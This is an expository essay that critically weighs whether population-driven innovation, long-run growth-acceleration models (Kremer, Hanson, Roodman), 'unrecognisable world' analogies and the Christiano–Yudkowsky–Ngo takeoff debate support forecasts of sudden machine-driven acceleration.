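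The relationship was far from proportional. Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only about five and a half times as many kinds of tool. This pattern is closer to Henrich's model, in which each doubling of the population brings the same small gain, than to Kremer's first step, in which twice as many people make twice as many inventions. But the island data show how many kinds of tool people had at one time, while Kremer's model describes how fast they invented new ones.

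Mark Collard, who co-wrote the 2016 critique, had earlier worked with colleagues to compare the toolkits of foragers. They found that the number and complexity of tools correlated with how risky the environment was rather than with population size. Where winters are long and food is scarce, a failed hunt can be fatal, so an elaborate harpoon is worth the effort of making.

Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one other explanation. Six did not find that population size mattered. The two that did were Kline and Boyd's study and a study of 45 small food-producing societies by Collard's team. Vaesen's team adds that specialisation might explain even these two results. In a large society, some people can spend their lives as boatbuilders or smiths, which allows for more complicated tools however accurately people copy.

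Henrich had already argued that studies of this kind can measure the wrong population. Anthropologists usually record the size of the group they visited, but *N* in his model is the number of people who learn from one another. One commonly used set of figures covers only about a quarter of Tasmania's population. Foragers in the Kalahari live far apart but share techniques across a very large area, so the size of a single band is a poor guide to how many people its members can learn from.

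This could explain why population mattered among the Pacific islands, where the sea sets fairly clear limits on each population, but not among foragers on continents. It also makes the theory harder to refute. Unless researchers measure contact separately, a defender can always explain a small group with elaborate tools by saying it must have been in contact with other groups.

### Population in the ice age

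In 2009, Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas proposed that population drove technology in the Pleistocene too, which could explain the sudden spread of art and elaborate tools without Klein's mutation. They used a version of Henrich's model in which learners first copy a parent and may then copy someone else, with more skilled people attracting more learners. In their simulations, denser populations with more movement between groups kept harder skills.

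They then used genetic data to estimate when each part of the world first became as densely populated as Europe was around 45,000 years ago, when art and complex tools became common there. In some regions, similar finds appeared at about the predicted time. Differences in population density would explain why art and complex tools appeared at different dates in different places, without any difference in people's brains.

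Vaesen and colleagues reply that the model predicts gradual improvement whenever a population grows, not a sudden change at a particular density. When they compared the finds with when each population began to grow, the prediction failed in sub-Saharan Africa, Australia and much of Asia. Newer genetic estimates fit even worse. They indicate that Africa's population was shrinking between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, when the new behaviour appeared there, and that Europe's was at its lowest when the same change reached it.

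The newer estimates don't settle the matter either. Geneticists infer past population sizes from how closely living people are related, which gives the number of ancestors who left descendants. A population could have been much larger and better connected than that without leaving any trace in living people's DNA. Population may partly explain the patchy African record of beads and blades, but nobody has shown that population changes match the dates of these finds.

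Henrich suggested that group size might also explain some of the differences between Neanderthals' technology and that of the people who replaced them. If he is right, the Neanderthals' extinction is much weaker evidence that a small advantage in ability has enormous effects.

### More minds or better minds?

If the number of minds matters, the constant-brain argument's conclusion does not follow. A factory can double its output by hiring more workers of the same skill, but its output still depends on how well they work.

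In Kremer's model, technology grows at the rate *gp*, where *g* is each person's inventiveness and *p* is the population, so doubling either has the same effect. This is the product rule from the discussion of limiting causes, with population as the factor that changed. This is also why some forecasters count copies of a machine as additional population. If the model is right, technology barely advanced in prehistory partly because so little thinking was going on, and greater individual ability would have sped it up.

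Ability matters more in Henrich's model. Suppose more able people lose less when they copy an expert, so that *α*/*β* falls from 9 to 7. Then 616 people can keep up a skill that would otherwise need 4,550, about seven times as many. But this applies to keeping a difficult skill, and someone who learns quickly from others isn't necessarily good at inventing.

The gains may also be temporary. In a variant by the economist Charles Jones, which Kremer discusses, each proportional improvement becomes harder to find as technology advances. Once population no longer depends on technology, a one-time rise in ability or numbers speeds up progress only for a while. The rate stays high only if the number or ability of inventors keeps growing.

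More people can't make up for an ability that nobody has, because if *g* is zero, *gp* is zero however large *p* becomes. A 2003 study by Carel van Schaik and colleagues, which Henrich cites, found more learned habits in chimpanzee and orangutan groups whose members had more opportunity to spend time with individuals outside their close family. So contact helps other apes too, but no group of them, however sociable, has built up knowledge as people have.

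## Does the long record of acceleration predict another jump?

In Kremer's model, growth speeds up smoothly as population rises. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, used similar figures and found long stretches of steady growth separated by two abrupt changes. In both accounts, growth has sped up enormously over the long run, and some forecasters expect machines to speed it up again.

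Both readings rely on estimates of world output, the total value of the goods and services people produce in a year. Nobody recorded output in the ice age, but most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, so economists estimate early output by multiplying a guess at the population by the cost of staying alive. One common figure for 10,000 BC is 4 million people times $400 each, or $1.6 billion.

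### Hanson's phases

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a few exponential curves to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years, each describing a phase in which output doubles at a fixed interval. Within each phase, a new kind of economy grows faster inside the old one and eventually becomes large enough to set the pace for the whole. Most fast-growing activities never do this, because the rest of the economy eventually limits them. Hanson suggests that a new phase may need an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology, which would explain why it did not start earlier.

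He gave rounder figures in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*:

| Phase | Doubling time (2008) | Speed-up over the phase before | Doubling time (preferred model, 2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | | 224,000 years |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 280-fold | 909 years |
| Industry | about 15 years | 60-fold | 6.3 years |

If the next speed-up is about as large as one of the last two, the world economy's doubling time would fall from 15 years to just under three weeks (a 280-fold speed-up) or to three months (a 60-fold speed-up). Even at the slower rate, the economy would grow 16-fold in a year.

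In 2008 Hanson himself gave a shorter range, from a week to a month. It follows from his preferred model, in which industry's true doubling time is 6.3 years and the world is still in the middle of a slow change from farming to industry. The model put the midpoint of that change in 2020, when growth should have been about halfway between the farming rate, which is close to zero, and the full industrial rate of about 11 percent a year. But world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of 3.7 percent a year. According to Fortune (2026), the World Bank projected in June that growth would slow to 2.5 percent in 2026, a rate at which output takes 28 years to double. A conflict in the Middle East and high oil prices explain part of that slowdown, so one bad year is weak evidence, but there is no sign of a phase in which output doubles every 6.3 years.

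The forecast also changed considerably between versions. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) put the next doubling time at between one month and four years. In the May 2000 paper, the preferred model gave 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, while a second model that fitted the data almost as well gave a range of about 2.6 weeks to four years. In the abstract of the final version, from December 2000, Hanson rightly says only that the record "weakly suggests" a much faster phase within a century.

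The main difficulty is that there have been only two speed-ups. If each is a random draw from the same bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the standard formula gives a 50 percent chance that the next one will be between about 34-fold and 490-fold. But the 95 percent range runs from a 160,000-fold slowdown to a more than two-billion-fold speed-up. Hanson sometimes adds a third case, the change from the slow growth of animal brains to the growth of the human population, but this compares the size of brains with the size of an economy.

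The timing of another jump is no easier to predict. By Hanson's count, output doubled nine times under foraging, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry. If industry were to last only as many doublings as foraging or farming did, a new phase would be overdue. If it lasts for 16 doublings, as the brain-growth phase did, the change would come by about 2075.

### Roodman's single curve

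David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, fitted one accelerating curve to world output since 10,000 BC. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman explains that he started there because earlier figures are especially conjectural, and because he thinks society took on its modern character only after language evolved, which he puts at 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. The core of his model is

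(1/*y*) d*y*/d*t* = *sy*ᴮ

Here *y* is world output, *s* is a constant and *B* measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time. If *B* is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output does, as it does with population in Kremer's model. Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimates *B* at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent, and the next doubling takes about 68 percent as long.

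If the rule held exactly from the doubling between 2000 and 2019, the next three doublings would take about 13, 9 and 6 years. As in Kremer's model, output would reach infinity at a definite date, the "explosion" date, which here is about 2060.

Real history has plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so Roodman added random shocks to the model. In one set of twenty runs starting in 10,000 BC, one economy exploded by 3000 BC and others had not exploded by AD 5000. When he started from actual output in 2019 instead, the median explosion year was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way.

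Roodman does not expect infinite output in 2047. His equation assumes that every invention spreads around the world instantly, when in fact adoption takes time, and it leaves out natural resources. When he added resources that growth could use up, his simulated economy shot upwards and then collapsed. He interprets the infinite result as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could surge or crash. He considers AI the most plausible cause of a surge.

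The range of 16 years allows for random shocks and for imprecision in the fitted numbers, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong. Similar curves have given quite different dates:

- Hanson fitted one in 2000 that reached infinity in 2004.
- Von Foerster's curve for population reaches it in November 2026, although population growth has halved since 1968.
- Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, got 2052, give or take ten years. They interpreted the date as a change of regime.
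- AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* shows how much depends on the stretch of history. Growth between AD 500 and 1000 points to about 2100, but growth between 1300 and 1950 points to the later twentieth century.

Recent growth doesn't fit the 2047 date well either. If output followed a smooth curve that reached infinity in 2047, it would be growing about 9 percent a year in 2026, more than three times the rate the World Bank projects. The technical paper Roodman posted publicly in May 2026 is still dated June 2020 and has the same median year.

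### Milestones chosen by people living now

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil reached a similar conclusion without measuring output. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he charted milestones such as the first cells, stone tools, writing and the computer, and showed that the gaps between them kept shrinking. According to Roodman, François Meyer had already proposed a law of accelerating evolution in 1947, using four upswings in human history, which he dated to 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and 1750. Each gap between these upswings is about 40 percent as long as the one before.

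Critics object that people remember recent events better and divide them more finely. Suppose important events have always happened at the same rate, and someone lists nine from the last ten years, nine from the 90 years before that, and nine from the 900 years before that. The gaps in the list will average about one year, then ten, then a hundred, so a chart of them will show dramatic acceleration even though the rate never changed. Kurzweil drew on lists by many authors, which guards against one person's tastes, but all of them lived in modern times, so they could share the same bias.

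World output is better evidence than milestones because it is a quantity, so nobody has to decide which inventions matter, but it is only as reliable as the estimates.

### How good are the early figures?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, who studies the long-term effects of AI, found that Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to go back to one speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. He also looked at newer archaeological data, in which the number of radiocarbon-dated remains indicates population size. The most reliable data were, if anything, slightly at odds with steady acceleration.

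Plausible errors in these figures can reverse the conclusion. Kremer estimates that there were about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. Population doubled about every 1,850 years in the first period and every 1,130 years in the second, which looks like acceleration. But Paul Christiano, who defends continuous acceleration, accepts that the estimate for AD 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true figure was 255 million, population doubled about every 1,670 years in the first period and every 2,040 in the second, so growth slowed.

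Garfinkel fitted a curve to the population estimates up to 1700 and got an exponent between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, and an exponent of zero means ordinary exponential growth. So the clear evidence of acceleration comes from the last few centuries, and Garfinkel thinks a single transition around the Industrial Revolution explains it at least as well as a trend thousands of years old. A single transition would give much less reason than a long trend to expect another jump.

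The foraging era is even less well documented. Hanson had only two population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC, about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million people 750,000 years ago. His doubling time assumes steady growth between such estimates. Kremer's figures of 1 million people in 300,000 BC and 4 million in 10,000 BC give a doubling time of about 145,000 years instead.

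Hanson admits that the early data are poor. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he proposes testing his model by checking whether growth accelerated smoothly from around 100,000 years ago until farming was well established, without a separate revolution 50,000 years ago. He cites discoveries suggesting that stone-tipped spears and settled life began earlier and more gradually than archaeologists had thought. These discoveries count against a sudden revolution, but they can't confirm his growth rates because they show when people first did certain things, not how fast the population or its output was growing.

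### Steps or a curve?

Christiano prefers an accelerating curve to Hanson's phases because it is simpler. Hanson's phases need eight adjustable numbers, while a basic accelerating curve needs about three, and a model with more adjustable numbers should fit better even if it is wrong. Christiano also argues that growth since 1500 looks like continuous acceleration and fits three exponential phases badly.

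In the discussion of his post, Garfinkel replied that there is no reason for a transition between two kinds of economy to follow a neat formula. After 1500, for example, Old World populations grew partly because of a one-off event, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas. He also pointed out that farmers could build up land, animals and tools in a way that mobile foragers could not, and that industrial societies have fossil fuels and organised research.

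To test his model on the Industrial Revolution, Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700 and used it to predict output in 1820. Actual output was higher than in about 95 percent of his simulations. When he repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, output was again unexpectedly high, even though the data used to fit the model now included the earlier surge. This suggests a break with the past. Since 1990, output has been lower than the model predicts.

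Roodman therefore accepts that growth may speed up in episodes, but he denies that this makes an explosion less likely. If Hanson's next phase doubled output every few weeks, the phase after that could follow within months, so growth that rises in steps can also accelerate towards infinity. Garfinkel's reading, in which there was only a single transition, avoids this conclusion, and the data are too poor to rule it out.

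We could also estimate the chance of another jump without a model, from how often growth has sped up before. The version of Tom Davidson's report on explosive growth published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) includes an argument of this kind. The result depends heavily on how we count. By Hanson's figures, growth has sped up twice in about 26 doublings of output, or once every 13 doublings. If output doubles every 28 years from now on, that rate implies about a 19 percent chance of another speed-up by 2100. If we count by years instead, two speed-ups in two million years imply a chance of less than one in 10,000. Counting by doublings makes more sense if economic activity itself produces the breakthroughs, but whether it does is the point in dispute.

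### Falling birth rates

Defenders of acceleration have an explanation for the slower growth of recent decades. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson argues that one theory can explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth since. For most of history, as in Kremer's model, extra output supported more people, who had more ideas. Since richer parents began to have fewer children, extra output has made people richer without producing many more inventors. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson adds that if new ideas become harder to find, even steady growth requires a growing population, so the lack of acceleration since 1880 is unsurprising. But if machines could do the work of inventors, more output would buy more machines, and the feedback from output to new ideas would return.

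Roodman illustrates why this matters with an economy that has one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. If investment doubles everything except technology, output doubles, because the world has in effect made a copy of its economy. If technology doubles as well, each input also produces twice as much, so output rises fourfold. Investing the same share of this larger output adds four units to each input, making six of each, and output rises ninefold to 36. If population or technology instead grows at a fixed rate regardless of output, the economy can settle into steady growth.

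The birth-rate explanation fits the broad timing but doesn't fit American history well. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7 percent a year. If new ideas depend on a growing population, income growth should have slowed. A defender can answer that a rising share of people went into research, and that Americans also used ideas from abroad. That may be right, but then total population is a poor measure of how many people are inventing things.

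The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that a small change in one assumption can turn these forecasts from accelerating growth to slowing growth. Suppose output is *K*ᵃ, where *K* is the stock of machines and everything else people can build up, and people invest a tenth of output. If *K* starts at one unit, it grows by 10 percent a year at first. If *a* is exactly 1, growth stays at that rate. If *a* is 1.1, growth has risen to 20 percent by the time *K* is a thousand times as large, and output eventually races towards infinity. If *a* is 0.9, growth has fallen to 5 percent by then and keeps falling.

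This is a strong objection to any forecast of infinite growth, but a weaker one to a forecast of a very large boom, because in the example *K* still grows a thousandfold before its growth rate halves. We can't learn from the long record which value of *a* would apply to an economy run by machines, because no such economy has existed.

### What the record contains about ability

People in the farming and industrial eras had nearly the same brains. By Hanson's figures, economic growth sped up 60-fold between the two eras, with no known rise in innate ability large enough to explain it. The record of these eras therefore contains no measurement of how growth responds to a gain in ability.

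The foraging phase is different because it includes much of the growth of the human brain. Hanson starts it two million years ago, with what he calls "protohumans". Garfinkel suspects that human evolution was the main cause of population growth for much of the phase. If so, this is the part of the record where greater ability should have affected growth. But there are so few population estimates that nobody can tell whether growth sped up as brains grew. Hanson's model uses a single steady growth rate for the whole phase, which reflects the lack of data as much as what happened.

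In Roodman's equation, ability would be part of the constant *s*. Doubling *s* would double the growth rate at every level of output and halve the time left before the explosion. This follows from the form of the equation, as the effect of inventiveness does in Kremer's model. Roodman fitted *s* as a constant over 12,000 years, so his good fit is not evidence of what would happen if *s* changed.

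Hanson's forecast doesn't require machines more able than people. He points out that about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a cheap substitute for human labour would affect nearly everything. The substitute he favoured in 2008 was a computer copy of a human brain, no more able than the original. Manufacturers could produce such workers far faster than parents can raise and educate children, and Hanson thought this would be enough for very rapid growth. If he is right, growth would speed up because there were more workers, and we would learn little from it about the effect of making workers more intelligent.

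## Does an unrecognisable world require a more intelligent mind?

Growth rates are hard to picture, so popular writers often ask how the present would look to a visitor from the past. A visitor who found it unrecognisable might be confused only at first, or might never be able to understand it. Initial confusion is weak evidence that a more intelligent mind built the present world, or that a more intelligent machine would soon build one just as strange to us.

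### Eight hundred lifetimes

Toffler, in *Future Shock* (1970), divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of 62 years each. He wrote that people spent 650 of them in caves. Writing could carry knowledge effectively from one lifetime to the next only in the last 70. Large numbers of people saw print only in the last six, and nobody used an electric motor before the last two. Most goods in daily use came from the 800th. Toffler introduces the figures with "It has been observed" and names no source.

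Some of the details are wrong. Caves preserve remains unusually well, but most foragers lived in the open. Writing first appeared 5,000 to 6,000 years ago, or 80 to 100 lifetimes.

Counting lifetimes measures how recently things first appeared, not how much they changed people's lives. How recent they seem also depends on the starting date. If Toffler had started 300,000 years ago, he would have counted about 4,800 lifetimes, and writing would have seemed much more recent. His list has the same weakness as Kurzweil's milestones, because someone living now chose the items.

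Toffler also quotes the economist Kenneth Boulding, who said that almost as much had happened since his birth as before it. Boulding meant that for many statistics of human activity, half of the total came within living memory. But anything that grows at a steady percentage rate gives this impression, including the hypothetical stock of techniques that doubles every 20,000 years, so the impression is not evidence that growth has sped up.

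Toffler worried that people could adapt only so fast, and he predicted that before the end of the twentieth century millions would suffer "future shock", a disorientation caused by too much change in too short a time. He did not claim that the people of the 800th lifetime were more intelligent than those of the first.

### Would the visitor die of shock?

The blogger Tim Urban turned the comparison into a thought experiment in Wait But Why's *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2015), which opens with Vinge's comparison of the coming change to the rise of human life. It goes roughly like this:

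1. Bring a man from 1750 to 2015 and show him cars, recorded music and a smartphone. The shock might kill him.
2. Let him try the same trick by bringing someone from 1500 to 1750. That visitor would be impressed but would survive.
3. To kill a visitor with the sights of 1750, he would have to fetch a forager from about 12,000 BC.
4. That forager would have to go back more than 100,000 years further, to find someone who had never seen fire or heard language.

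Urban calls each of these intervals a "Die Progress Unit". They shrink in length from over 100,000 years to about 12,000 (nearly 14,000 by his own dates) and then to a couple of hundred years. When he repeated the story in a talk, with George Washington as the visitor, Knowledge at Wharton described the unit as "tongue-in-cheek but not entirely".

The unit measures an adult's imagined reaction on the first day. Nobody can observe that reaction, so Urban's intervals are his own guesses about what would be shocking. Some of the guesses are doubtful. His suggestion that the idea of being indoors would have amazed a forager from 12,000 BC would not hold for every forager, because people in the eastern Mediterranean were already living in villages by then.

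Urban's earliest step is the weakest. Hominins were using fire regularly hundreds of thousands of years before the date he needs. Nobody knows when language began, but if the earliest visitor came from a population biologically incapable of it, he would differ from his host in innate capacity. Urban puts this comparison on the same scale as the one between us and the man from 1750, who differs from us only in upbringing.

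### Four meanings of "unrecognisable"

A world might be unrecognisable because its surroundings look strange, because its institutions are strange, because an adult newcomer could never understand it, or because even a child raised in it could not learn it. Understanding a world here means knowing it as well as an ordinary resident does. Most people can use a phone and a bank account but could not build a phone or run a bank.

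The table applies each meaning to three people who arrive in a rich country today. The farmer is European.

| Meaning | Forager of 50,000 years ago | Farmer of 1750 | Person of 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surroundings look strange | Nearly all of them | Mostly, though not fields, bread or churches | Phones and screens, but little in the kitchen |
| The institutions are strange | Nearly all, including money, schools and states | Some, such as state pensions, but not money, rent or courts | Very few |
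| An adult could not come to understand it | Probably false for daily life, uncertain for reading and science | False | False |
| A child could not learn it | Probably false | False | False |

We can be fairly confident of the answers for the farmer. Over the last two centuries, huge numbers of adults have moved from farming villages to industrial cities, found work and raised children who thought the city was normal. We hardly need a thought experiment for the person of 1970, because everyone now over 56 was alive then. Unlike Urban's visitor, they had decades to adjust, and some of them struggle with online banking. But most have learned to live with technology that would have astonished them in 1970.

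The forager is the difficult case because we can't study anyone who grew up 50,000 years ago. The closest evidence comes from people who encountered industrial technology suddenly.

### First contact in New Guinea

Until about 1930, outsiders believed that the mountainous interior of New Guinea was almost empty. Then Australian gold prospectors, including three brothers named Leahy, walked into its valleys. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Reckoning*, about a million people lived there in huts of timber and grass and used stone tools. The highlanders did not know that anyone lived beyond the mountains, and at first they suspected that the white men were spirits.

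The world the newcomers brought was strange enough to meet Urban's standard. What the highlanders did next is better evidence of whether they understood it. *Coffee, market economy and informality in late colonial Goroka, Papua New Guinea* (Conroy, 2016) follows the people of one highland district, who soon replaced stone axes with steel. This greatly reduced the time men spent on their share of growing food. At first the men used much of the extra time for warfare, and later for ceremonial exchanges of pigs and shells.

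They also quickly learned how prices worked in the new trade. Highlanders prized sea shells, which had previously reached them only through long chains of traders. Men would work for a month building an airstrip for one cowrie shell that cost the Europeans a shilling plus freight. As aircraft brought in shells by the load, their value fell, and people who lived near the Europeans profited by trading with more distant groups who had not yet heard about the drop.

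Coffee came after the Second World War. The people of Goroka produced 100 tons in 1958–59 and 2,500 tons in 1967–68, and they did much of the planting while the government was discouraging it. In 1968 ten of the most prominent local business leaders owned an average of about 9,000 coffee trees each and had interests in shops, trucks, cattle and restaurants. Almost all of them were also active in the new elected councils or the national assembly. By the mid-1970s women had also formed savings groups, lending each other money to establish trust and then investing together, most often in trucks. All this happened within little more than 40 years, or about two-thirds of one of Toffler's lifetimes, of the first government patrol across the highlands in 1933.

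Conroy warns against exaggerating how completely people had adopted a market economy. Most growers still lived mainly from their gardens, and in 1972–73 the average household earned only about 45 Australian dollars from coffee. In the late 1960s Europeans still owned every large firm in the town, and local owners later relied on foreign managers. Colonial rule and a lack of capital probably caused much of this, so it is weak evidence that people could not understand business.

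People can also use an institution without knowing where its products come from. Allen studied New Guinea villagers who took up coffee, shops and passenger vehicles, and also "cargo cults", religious movements whose followers expected ritual to bring them European wealth. The two kinds of activity spread in similar patterns. A villager who was wrong about how factories made goods could still run a shop, just as a London shopkeeper can sell phones without knowing how they work.

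The age of the learners matters too. A man of 40 in 1968 had been about five when the patrol came through. Robin Anderson and Bob Connolly interviewed witnesses of the first meetings for their film and book *First Contact*. Most of the surviving highlanders had been children or teenagers at the time, as mindstalk (2016) points out in *First Contact*. The trade in steel and shells shows that adults could adapt within a few years, but the later success in business is mainly evidence of what people can learn if they start young.

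### Not relics of the Stone Age

The highlanders lived differently from early humans. The Christian Science Monitor's *The World Until Yesterday*, a review of a book by the biologist Jared Diamond, describes people in traditional societies as living much as individuals "lived throughout the ages". But according to World Rainforest Movement's *First contact in Papua New Guinea*, the highlanders had been growing vegetables for over nine thousand years. Their main crop by the 1930s, the sweet potato, originally came from the Americas. They also had a long tradition of saving, lending and competing for prestige through wealth, which probably made commerce easier to learn. We therefore can't infer from their experience how a forager would have fared.

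Aboriginal Australians are a closer comparison, since they lived by foraging until Europeans arrived. In *Yali's Question*, the prologue to *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Diamond wrote that they and New Guineans "routinely master industrial technologies when given opportunities to do so". He added that New Guinean villagers look stupid to Westerners when they first visit a town, and that he looks stupid to the villagers when he tries to follow a jungle trail. Both impressions come from a lack of practice. Diamond also suggested that New Guineans are probably more intelligent than Europeans for genetic reasons, but he based this on personal impressions and a guess about natural selection, so it deserves no more weight than the opposite claim.

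The success of recent foragers shows that people who grow up without farms or metal can learn to live with both. But these foragers have as many generations behind them as anyone else, so their success can't show that people 50,000 years ago had brains capable of the same learning. That depends on separate evidence that living peoples inherited their capacity from a shared population about 70,000 years ago. If they did, a child from 50,000 years ago could probably learn to live in our world.

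### The changes since 1970

The strangeness of a world doesn't seem to measure the intelligence of the people in it, because over the last 150 years strangeness did not grow fastest when minds improved most. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon argued that daily life in the United States changed more between 1870 and 1970 than it has since, and he found a similar slowdown in other rich countries. In 1870 most American families carried water into the house, burned wood or coal for heat, and used an outdoor toilet. By 1970 the typical home had running water, electricity, a refrigerator, a telephone and a television, and the household usually had a car. Gordon thought that progress after 1970 was concentrated in entertainment, communication and computing, while homes, kitchens and the speed of travel changed much less.

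A commentary from the Hudson Institute objects that when COVID-19 began, tens of millions of Americans found they could do their jobs from home, because the necessary hardware and software had developed while well-known observers were lamenting the end of progress. An office worker's living room might look much as it did in 1970 but now be her workplace. Gordon also wrote before people could hold long conversations with computer programs. Such conversations would probably surprise a visitor from 1970 more than anything in the street.

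Appearances can hide important changes, but this objection only partly undermines Gordon's comparison. He had already made an exception for communication and computing, and working from home is a smaller change than getting running water. The comparison is most reliable for the physical side of daily life.

Toffler wrote at the end of Gordon's hundred years of rapid change. He calculated that output in the advanced countries was doubling about every 15 years, and thought the doubling time was still shrinking. Growth in those countries then slowed. Changes in people's innate capacity don't explain why their surroundings changed faster and then more slowly, because nobody thinks that capacity rose sharply in 1870 and stopped rising in 1970.

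### Strange worlds made by similar minds

A forager would have found the world of 1750 bizarre, as a farmer of 1750 would find ours. Yet genetic changes between these people were small at most, and ancient DNA from West Eurasia shows a trend close to zero over the last 2,000 years in genetic variants associated with test scores. People with much the same innate capacity have therefore made their surroundings and institutions unrecognisable at least twice. If this happens again, that alone will not be a sign that a more intelligent mind was responsible.

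Schools, writing and computers let people solve problems that their ancestors could not. A defender could call this a rise in intelligence, but it is a rise in realised ability, which needs no greater innate capacity than ours. Ordinary minds have made the world unrecognisable before, though greater innate capacity could also do so.

### What a chimpanzee can't learn

Urban's second comparison is between minds that really do differ. In the talk that Knowledge at Wharton reported, he asked the audience to imagine explaining to a chimpanzee how people built a skyscraper. In a passage from his post, quoted in Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016), he argues that the chimpanzee can't even absorb that skyscrapers can be built, and that people would be equally unable to grasp what a sufficiently advanced machine could do, even if it tried to explain.

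Unlike the man from 1750, a chimpanzee does not catch up if it starts young. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised an infant chimpanzee named Viki in their home, and after years of training she could say only about four words. Speech is an unfair test, because chimpanzees have poor control of their voices. Kanzi did much better with symbols, but neither he nor any other ape has learned to read a book or keep accounts. Tests also suggest that well before children start school, they are far ahead of apes in the skills needed to learn from others.

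The chimpanzee example supports the strongest meaning of "unrecognisable", a world that even a child could not learn, and here a difference in innate capacity is the likely explanation. The time travellers don't support that meaning, because every one of them after Urban's doubtful first step could have learned the new world if they had grown up in it. A forecaster who uses their shock to suggest that we would be as lost as the chimpanzee has changed the meaning of "unrecognisable" partway through the argument.

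The comparison with chimpanzees also doesn't show how much more able than us a machine would have to be before we could no longer follow its explanations. People already fail to learn parts of their own world, such as advanced mathematics, and rely on others who can. A world can also become impossible to understand without looking strange. If a machine designed a medicine whose workings no person could ever learn, the medicine could still look like an ordinary white tablet.

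## Does the human case carry over to machines?

Forecasters who expect machines to overtake people suddenly often point out that hominins surpassed the other apes within a few million years. That history supports their forecast only if machine ability jumps as hominin ability did and the extra ability then speeds up technology. A person could accept either claim without the other. Researchers can now measure some of the effects of capable machines on research and business, though only over short periods.

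### Selecting for usefulness

In 2018 Paul Christiano wrote an essay about "takeoff", forecasters' word for the period in which machines go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He argued that the human jump is a poor guide to takeoff, for roughly these reasons:

1. Chimpanzees leave more offspring by finding food, handling rivals and raising their young. Designing tools and passing on knowledge help very little.
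2. Simple changes might therefore make chimpanzees much better at technology, although natural selection had no reason to favour them.
3. Natural selection can't look ahead, and it acts mainly on individuals. Someone who teaches others gains little from it, even if the group eventually gains a great deal.
4. When circumstances change and a neglected skill begins to pay, selection can improve it quickly. Technology could therefore leap ahead while success at leaving offspring rose smoothly.
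5. Engineers select machines for usefulness all along. They will adopt helpful changes as soon as they find them, so usefulness should rise more steadily.

Similarly, if a breeder who had selected horses only for speed started selecting for jumping, the horses might improve quickly at first, but only because nobody had selected for jumping before.

Steady progress can still be fast. Christiano predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, more than seven times the rate the World Bank projected for 2026.

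Yudkowsky replied to him (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), accepting that ability might rise along a different curve when engineers select for it. But he pointed out that natural selection never favoured building nuclear reactors, yet brains shaped by chipping handaxes and outwitting other people turned out to be able to build them. He argued that a fairly small number of genetic changes must have made humans capable in many fields at once, so designs that do this exist and engineers could come across one. He also rejected the idea that something with 95 percent of the technology should have at least 10 percent of the effect, because chimpanzees have perhaps 95 percent of our brain machinery and can't get a tenth of the way to the Moon.

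His argument does show that a small change in design can have very broad effects. It is less convincing about what comes before the change, because a comparison between two living species leaves out the extinct ones in between. *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals made tools and lived far outside the chimpanzees' range. If they were still alive, the step from chimpanzee to human would look much less like a single leap. Christiano's argument requires only that machines of intermediate ability will be useful, and these extinct hominins used tools better than chimpanzees do.

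### Ngo's two questions

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought Christiano's argument plausible but far from convincing. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he divided it into two claims. He gave a 50 percent chance that simple changes could have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their machines. Christiano's argument needs both claims to be true, so if they are independent, it has a 15 percent chance of holding in full. Ngo called his estimates very rough, and he shifted only slightly towards expecting a sudden takeoff because many other considerations also matter.

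He considered three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture:

- **It would not help them much (40 percent).** Culture may pay off only in animals that are already good at thinking and at dealing with one another. Small gains in the accuracy of copying, for instance, can make a technique last many times longer.
- **It would help, but selection did not favour it (45 percent).** Language is useless to a lone speaker, and listeners may be deceived or fail to return the favour.
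- **It is too complex for them to acquire (15 percent).** An infant's ability to learn a language, for example, may depend on many earlier improvements.

Christiano's argument fits the second explanation best. Ngo doubted it partly because animals have overcome similar obstacles to other kinds of cooperation, perhaps by starting among relatives. If the first explanation is right, engineers face the same problem as natural selection. They could select for usefulness from the beginning and still see little reward until a machine crossed the threshold.

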